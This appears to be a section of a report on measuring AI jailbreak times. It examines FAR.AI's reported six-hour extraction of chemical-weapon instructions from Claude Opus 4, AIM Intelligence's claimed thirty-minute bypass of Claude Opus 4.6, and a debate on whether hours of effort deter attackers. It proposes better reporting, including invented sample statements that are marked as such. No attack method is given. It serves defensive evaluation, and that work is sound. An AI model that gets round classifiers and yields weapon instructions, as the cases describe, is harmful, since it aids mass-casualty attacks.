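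*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers a good way to choose methods for the replay. It collected about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been part of the classifiers' training data. Separating the data by person is safer than separating it by request, because one person's attacks often resemble each other. A replay can show that an old gap is still open, but not that a system is secure, because nobody in a replay reacts to a refusal.

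A retest also needs both old and new questions. Without the old ones, organisers can't tell whether a longer time comes from better defences or harder questions. But if a developer has trained its classifiers on the old questions, or on close copies of them, testers may take much longer on the old questions than on the new ones. A large gap would suggest that the safeguards have improved mainly on the test itself.

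The next table uses invented median times to show why both groups of testers are needed. The returning testers attacked the old version in the original test.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Returning testers | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Fresh testers | 10 hours | 25 hours |

If the organisers used only returning testers, they would conclude that the repairs had achieved nothing. The fresh testers took two and a half times as long on the new version, so the defences had improved, but the returning testers' experience had hidden the improvement. The returning testers' eight-hour result is still worth reporting because it estimates how quickly a practised attacker could break the new version. Each fresh tester should attack only one version, because experience gained on the first could affect their time on the second.

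Fully retesting every update would cost too much for most developers. They could instead replay old methods after each change, which software can do in a few hours. They could then bring in human testers when the main model changes, when they alter the safeguards' thresholds or design, or when someone publishes a new kind of attack. Between those tests, the published time should appear with its date and a list of the changes made since.

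Outside testers can follow this schedule only if the developer keeps giving them access. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic had earlier given government researchers systems at several stages of development. AISI could still find weaknesses in a later test, but Anthropic would have to fix them in a model that customers were already using.

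## Checking two public claims: six hours and thirty minutes

In May 2025, FAR.AI announced that one of its researchers had gotten instructions for a chemical weapon out of Claude Opus 4 in about six hours. In February 2026, AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul, announced that it had broken Claude Opus 4.6 in thirty minutes. Neither organization has published enough detail to show that Anthropic's safeguards became twelve times weaker in those nine months, as the two figures suggest at face value.

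Information about FAR.AI's test comes from several sources. FAR.AI's quarterly update, *2025 Q2* (2025), names the tester as Ian McKenzie, a research engineer, and says that he developed the attack on the day Anthropic released the model. The six-hour figure appears in *Claude 4 You*, thezvi's blog post about the release, which also quotes part of the original announcement by Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive. Coffey, in *AI Endgame*, quotes a newsletter in which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reports that one researcher obtained more than 15 pages of detailed instructions. The newsletter doesn't name the researcher, but the model, timing and subject all match McKenzie's test.

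AIM Intelligence's claims come from a press release that CIO Influence published as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*. The release also mentions an earlier attack on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table covers the six parts of a claim for all three results.

| Part | FAR.AI on Claude Opus 4 | AIM Intelligence on Claude Opus 4.6 | AIM Intelligence on Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
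| Testers | One research engineer | The company's red team, size and training not stated | The company's red team, size and training not stated |
| Access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Version | The model on its release day | The model on its release day, 6 February | Not stated |
| Success | More than 15 pages on one chemical weapon, pass mark not stated | "Step-by-step" guidance on chemical and biological weapons, pass mark not stated | Filters "neutralised", pass mark not stated |
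| Clock | About six hours, start and end not stated | 30 minutes, start and end unclear | Under five minutes, start and end not stated |
| Failed attempts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### What FAR.AI's six hours measured

McKenzie was unusually well prepared. FAR.AI says his attack drew on its earlier research into getting past several layers of safeguards at once, and he had helped write ClearHarm, FAR.AI's set of harmful test questions. The six hours therefore measure how long a specialist needed to adapt existing research to a new product, and someone starting without that research would have needed longer.

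The six-hour figure is ambiguous even for a specialist. thezvi writes that FAR.AI found the bypass "in a six hour test", which could mean that McKenzie succeeded after six hours, or that he succeeded earlier and spent the remaining time collecting text. In the second case, six hours is an upper limit on how long the bypass took him.

The 15 pages show that the model produced more than a sentence or two, but not that the instructions would work. None of the accounts identifies who judged the instructions or what standard they used. Some people have said that language models judged them, and such graders tend to favor longer answers.

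It is also unclear how widely the method worked. The published result concerns one weapon, and FAR.AI says it extended the method to other domains only afterwards. thezvi calls the method a universal bypass, and the quoted part of Gleave's announcement describes it as repeatable, but a method can work on every question about one weapon and fail on most other questions in chemistry. To show that the method was universal, FAR.AI would have had to report how many different questions it tried and how many the model answered.

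The claim does show that on the day Anthropic released a model with its strictest protections to date, a skilled outsider needed no more than a working day to get long, detailed text about a chemical weapon. But Anthropic had not aimed those protections at chemical weapons.

### What Anthropic's protections covered in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of measures for models that might give substantial help to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but could no longer rule this out. In the main text of its announcement, it said the deployment measures were meant to limit misuse for CBRN weapons.

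According to a footnote, however, Anthropic was at first applying the measures only to biological weapons, because it believed these accounted for the vast majority of the risk. It was still considering whether to extend them to some of the other threats.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a formal reply to FAR.AI, but one of its employees responded in an online discussion soon after the release. The employee pointed out that FAR.AI's attack concerned chemistry, which was outside the scope of the strongest protections. Another participant wondered whether Anthropic had added this limit on scope after people began breaking the model, and looked for old copies of the announcement. The earliest archived copies already contained the limit, although Anthropic could have added it in the first hours, before those copies were made.

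FAR.AI accepted the correction. A member of the organisation later said that the team had missed the footnote when it wrote its first posts and had not meant to mislead anyone.

The limit affects how to interpret some of FAR.AI's other observations. Gleave reported that the input classifier flagged none of the team's queries after the opening message. The output classifier went so long without triggering that the team at first thought there wasn't one. If the strictest classifiers targeted biology, we would expect them not to flag chemistry, and their failure to do so is little evidence of how well they detect biology. But the team did eventually trigger the output classifier, so some screening of chemical content was evidently in place. Without knowing which classifier was triggered, outsiders can't tell how much protection McKenzie overcame.

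Anthropic also said that its main concern was long projects with many steps, and that the measures were not meant to stop people from extracting single pieces of commonly available information, although they often did. Fifteen pages of instructions are much closer to what Anthropic wanted to prevent, but judging how close requires separating what the model added from what was already easy to find.

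FAR.AI's result still matters because a leading model gave detailed help with a chemical weapon, whatever its developer had chosen to prioritise. Anthropic made the misunderstanding more likely by naming all four kinds of weapon in the main text and putting the exception in a footnote. The result is fair evidence of how Claude Opus 4 handled chemistry in May 2025, but it doesn't measure Anthropic's biological safeguards.

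FAR.AI later got past the biological safeguards. The same member of the organisation recalled that this took roughly 40 person-hours and produced a general method that could extract information in a range of settings. FAR.AI reported the vulnerability and Anthropic patched it. It may be one of the vulnerabilities FAR.AI mentions in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

Biology was plausibly better protected than chemistry, since AISI has also found biology much harder than other subjects. But the roughly sevenfold difference obtained by dividing 40 by six is unreliable. It compares two single timings, one of them a rough recollection, and the later method seems to have been more general. FAR.AI's team also knew the system better by then, which would have shortened the biology time and made the gap look smaller than it was.

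### AIM Intelligence's thirty minutes

AIM Intelligence's claim would matter more than FAR.AI's if confirmed, because it includes biology. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the same ASL-3 standard, whose protections had covered biological weapons from the start.

AIM Intelligence says that it broke the model "in just 30 minutes following its release". This could mean that the team worked for 30 minutes or that it succeeded within 30 minutes of the model becoming available. A company whose business is attacking models is likely to have methods ready on release day, and its chief technology officer, Ha-on Park, says in the press release that leading models share vulnerabilities. If the team used a method it already had, neither reading of the 30 minutes includes the time it took to develop that method.

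The press release first describes the output as content about one chemical agent and one virus, and later as content about two biological agents. The difference matters for a test of Anthropic's safeguards. Chemical content in 30 minutes would be unsurprising given what FAR.AI found in 2025, but accurate and complete instructions for a biological weapon in that time would be remarkable, because AISI's experts needed hours for the best-defended systems they tested.

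The gap may have a less dramatic explanation. The answers may have contained only general information that Anthropic allows, or AIM Intelligence may have counted any answer that was not a refusal. The safeguards may also have had a serious weakness that others had missed. AIM Intelligence did not say how many questions it asked, whether the model refused them when they were asked plainly, or what a specialist thought of the answers. Those details would help an outsider start to distinguish these explanations. It calls the output "actionable" but does not say who made that judgement.

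AIM Intelligence's explanation of the result is also incomplete. Citing Anthropic's system card, the company says that the model's refusal rate for one kind of legitimate research request fell from about 60% to 14%, and that this made a "near-universal" bypass possible. Refusing fewer legitimate requests is normally an improvement, though it could create a weakness if attackers can pass off harmful requests as legitimate ones. But the refusal rate describes only the main model, and biological content would also have had to get past separate classifiers, which the press release never mentions. The press release also doesn't quantify "near-universal".

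In one of its risk reports, Anthropic lists the other protections for ASL-3 models, including monitoring after a conversation, limits on who has access, and a process for responding quickly to new attacks. A 30-minute test may end before any of these takes effect. If Anthropic had closed the team's account the next day, the bypass would still have worked for those 30 minutes, but it would have been much less useful for a months-long project. AIM Intelligence does not say what happened to its account.

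The same risk report treats the production of known chemical and biological weapons as a single threat, so Anthropic's approach to chemistry seems to have changed since May 2025. Its classifiers may still screen one subject more strictly than the other.

The five-minute claim about Gemini 3 Pro is weaker still. According to CIO Influence, the team illustrated it by having the model produce a satirical presentation about its own failure, which suggests that the model was willing to make fun of itself. The press release does not say that Gemini gave any CBRN content, so the five minutes should not appear in a list of CBRN bypass times, and comparing it with the 30 minutes for Claude doesn't show that Claude was six times better protected.

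AIM Intelligence sells AI security products and services, so it has an interest in a fast result, and its claim needs evidence that others can check. No technical report, independent replication or reply from Anthropic to the thirty-minute claim appears to be public. The press release also doesn't say whether the company told Anthropic about its findings. For now, readers can conclude only that a security company says it obtained some prohibited content quickly.

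### Whether ten hours would stop anyone

Even a well-documented bypass time doesn't show whether the delay would matter to an attacker. This question came up after Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety standards, in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, credited the policy with making the safeguards on the company's models harder to bypass for certain dangerous uses.

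Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the policy, disagreed about how much this robustness was worth. He estimated that someone could break practically any model with about ten hours of effort. A weapons project takes so much longer that ten hours would barely inconvenience anyone serious. He saw at least a 75% chance that bypassing safeguards would remain a moderate obstacle at most, but added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

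Habryka argued that if universal bypasses were easy to develop, someone would have published one, and everyone else could then copy it in almost no time. He was not claiming that anyone could find a universal bypass in ten hours. He thought the more relevant comparison was a bypass for a single question, which he believed anyone who tried moderately hard could find.

Many of the people best able to find universal bypasses have reasons not to publish them. Bounty participants may sign confidentiality agreements, and FAR.AI reported its biological bypass to Anthropic so that the company could fix it. An attacker would have even less reason to publish. The absence of a public method is therefore only modest evidence that such methods are hard to find.

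Someone called Drake, probably Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that the example Habryka had linked was FAR.AI's chemical result, and that Anthropic's announcement had excluded chemical weapons. He guessed that comparable help with dangerous pathogens would be significantly harder to get, especially with the much better classifiers of 2026 in place. He asked for evidence that people could get past those classifiers on even a single biological topic without an enormous effort. Habryka had thought FAR.AI's result was such evidence, but accepted that he might be wrong.

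Drake was right that the chemical result could not support Habryka's argument. FAR.AI's later tests of Grok 4.5 show how much results can differ between the two subjects. But Drake also conceded that the focus on universal bypasses is not well justified if attackers have their own people who can develop new bypasses as they go.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the attacker spends the ten hours once or again for every question. The table uses the earlier example of a project with 60 questions that would take 20 days with an unprotected model, or 160 hours assuming eight-hour days.

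| How the effort builds up | Hours spent on bypasses | Compared with the 160-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours produce a method that works on every question | 10 | 6% |
| The first question takes ten hours and each later one takes one | 69 | 43% |
| Every question takes ten hours | 600 | 375% |

If one method works for every question, Habryka is clearly right that ten hours are trivial, but if each question takes another ten hours, the safeguards nearly quintuple the length of the project and many people would give up. A group with in-house skill probably falls somewhere in between, because its members would learn from each success. No public test appears to have measured how quickly people learn in this way. Organisers could measure it by asking a tester to find separate bypasses for ten questions in turn and timing each one. Requiring a new bypass for every question is a strong defence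 if the tenth takes nearly as long as the first, but if the tenth takes ten minutes, the focus on universal bypasses leaves a large gap.

The size of the project also matters. Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial spent an average of 148 hours, so another ten hours would have added 7%. A real project could last far longer, and even the 40 person-hours that FAR.AI spent on biology would be a small part of a year's work.

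Another participant in the discussion objected that the hours are not the only obstacle, since someone who needs many queries to find a bypass is much easier to catch. thezvi had described a similar rationale in 2025, saying that an attacker will probably be caught before the end if each step requires its own work and carries some chance of detection. If getting an answer to one question carried a 5% chance of losing access for good, the chance of losing access at some point over 60 questions would be about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). That risk is a much stronger deterrent than the hours alone, but only if attackers can't easily get around bans. thezvi doubted that these distinctions were fully real or the defences very robust, though he expected them to work out for the time being.

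One participant also asked whether an attacker working on a single question would collect several false answers and be unable to tell them from the correct one. Another had read a model's answer about a chemical weapon and found parts of it implausible. This objection is weaker for a group that includes a trained chemist or biologist, which is also the kind of group most likely to have someone who is good at attacking models.

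Habryka's argument is strongest when applied to organised groups and weakest as a description of the current biological safeguards. The only time reported for biological safeguards in the exchange was FAR.AI's 40 person-hours, which is four times his estimate and applies to a vulnerability Anthropic has since closed. A participant had also asked Pliny, a pseudonymous red-teamer known for breaking new models, whether the classifiers could be beaten. Pliny seemed to think so, but the participant was not sure the response counted as evidence.

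### Statements that would have made the numbers usable

Each claimant could have given the necessary information in one paragraph without revealing its method or any of the answers. The italicized details in the examples below are invented because no public account gives them.

FAR.AI could have written:

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one FAR.AI research engineer attacked it through an ordinary paid account. He specialises in attacks on layered safeguards and has no training in chemistry. After six hours of active work, not counting the earlier research behind the attack, he had more than 15 pages of instructions for one chemical weapon. The same method worked on six of ten other chemistry questions, all of which the model refused when he asked them plainly. Two chemists judged the instructions mostly accurate but found two gaps that would stop a novice. A colleague who tried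 a different approach for six hours got nothing. The account received 14 warnings and stayed open. Anthropic's strongest protections covered only biological weapons at the time, so this result does not measure them.

AIM Intelligence could have written:

Three members of the red team at AIM Intelligence, which sells AI security products and services, attacked Claude Opus 4.6 through the API, starting when it became available on 6 February. They used a method that had taken them about 60 hours to develop on other models. Within 30 minutes, one of them had answers to seven of ten chemistry questions and two of ten biology questions. The other two testers stopped after four hours without success in biology. An outside virologist, who did not know which model had written the answers, judged that neither biology answer went beyond a textbook. The team sent the method and the full record to Anthropic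 the same day, and Anthropic reproduced the chemistry results.
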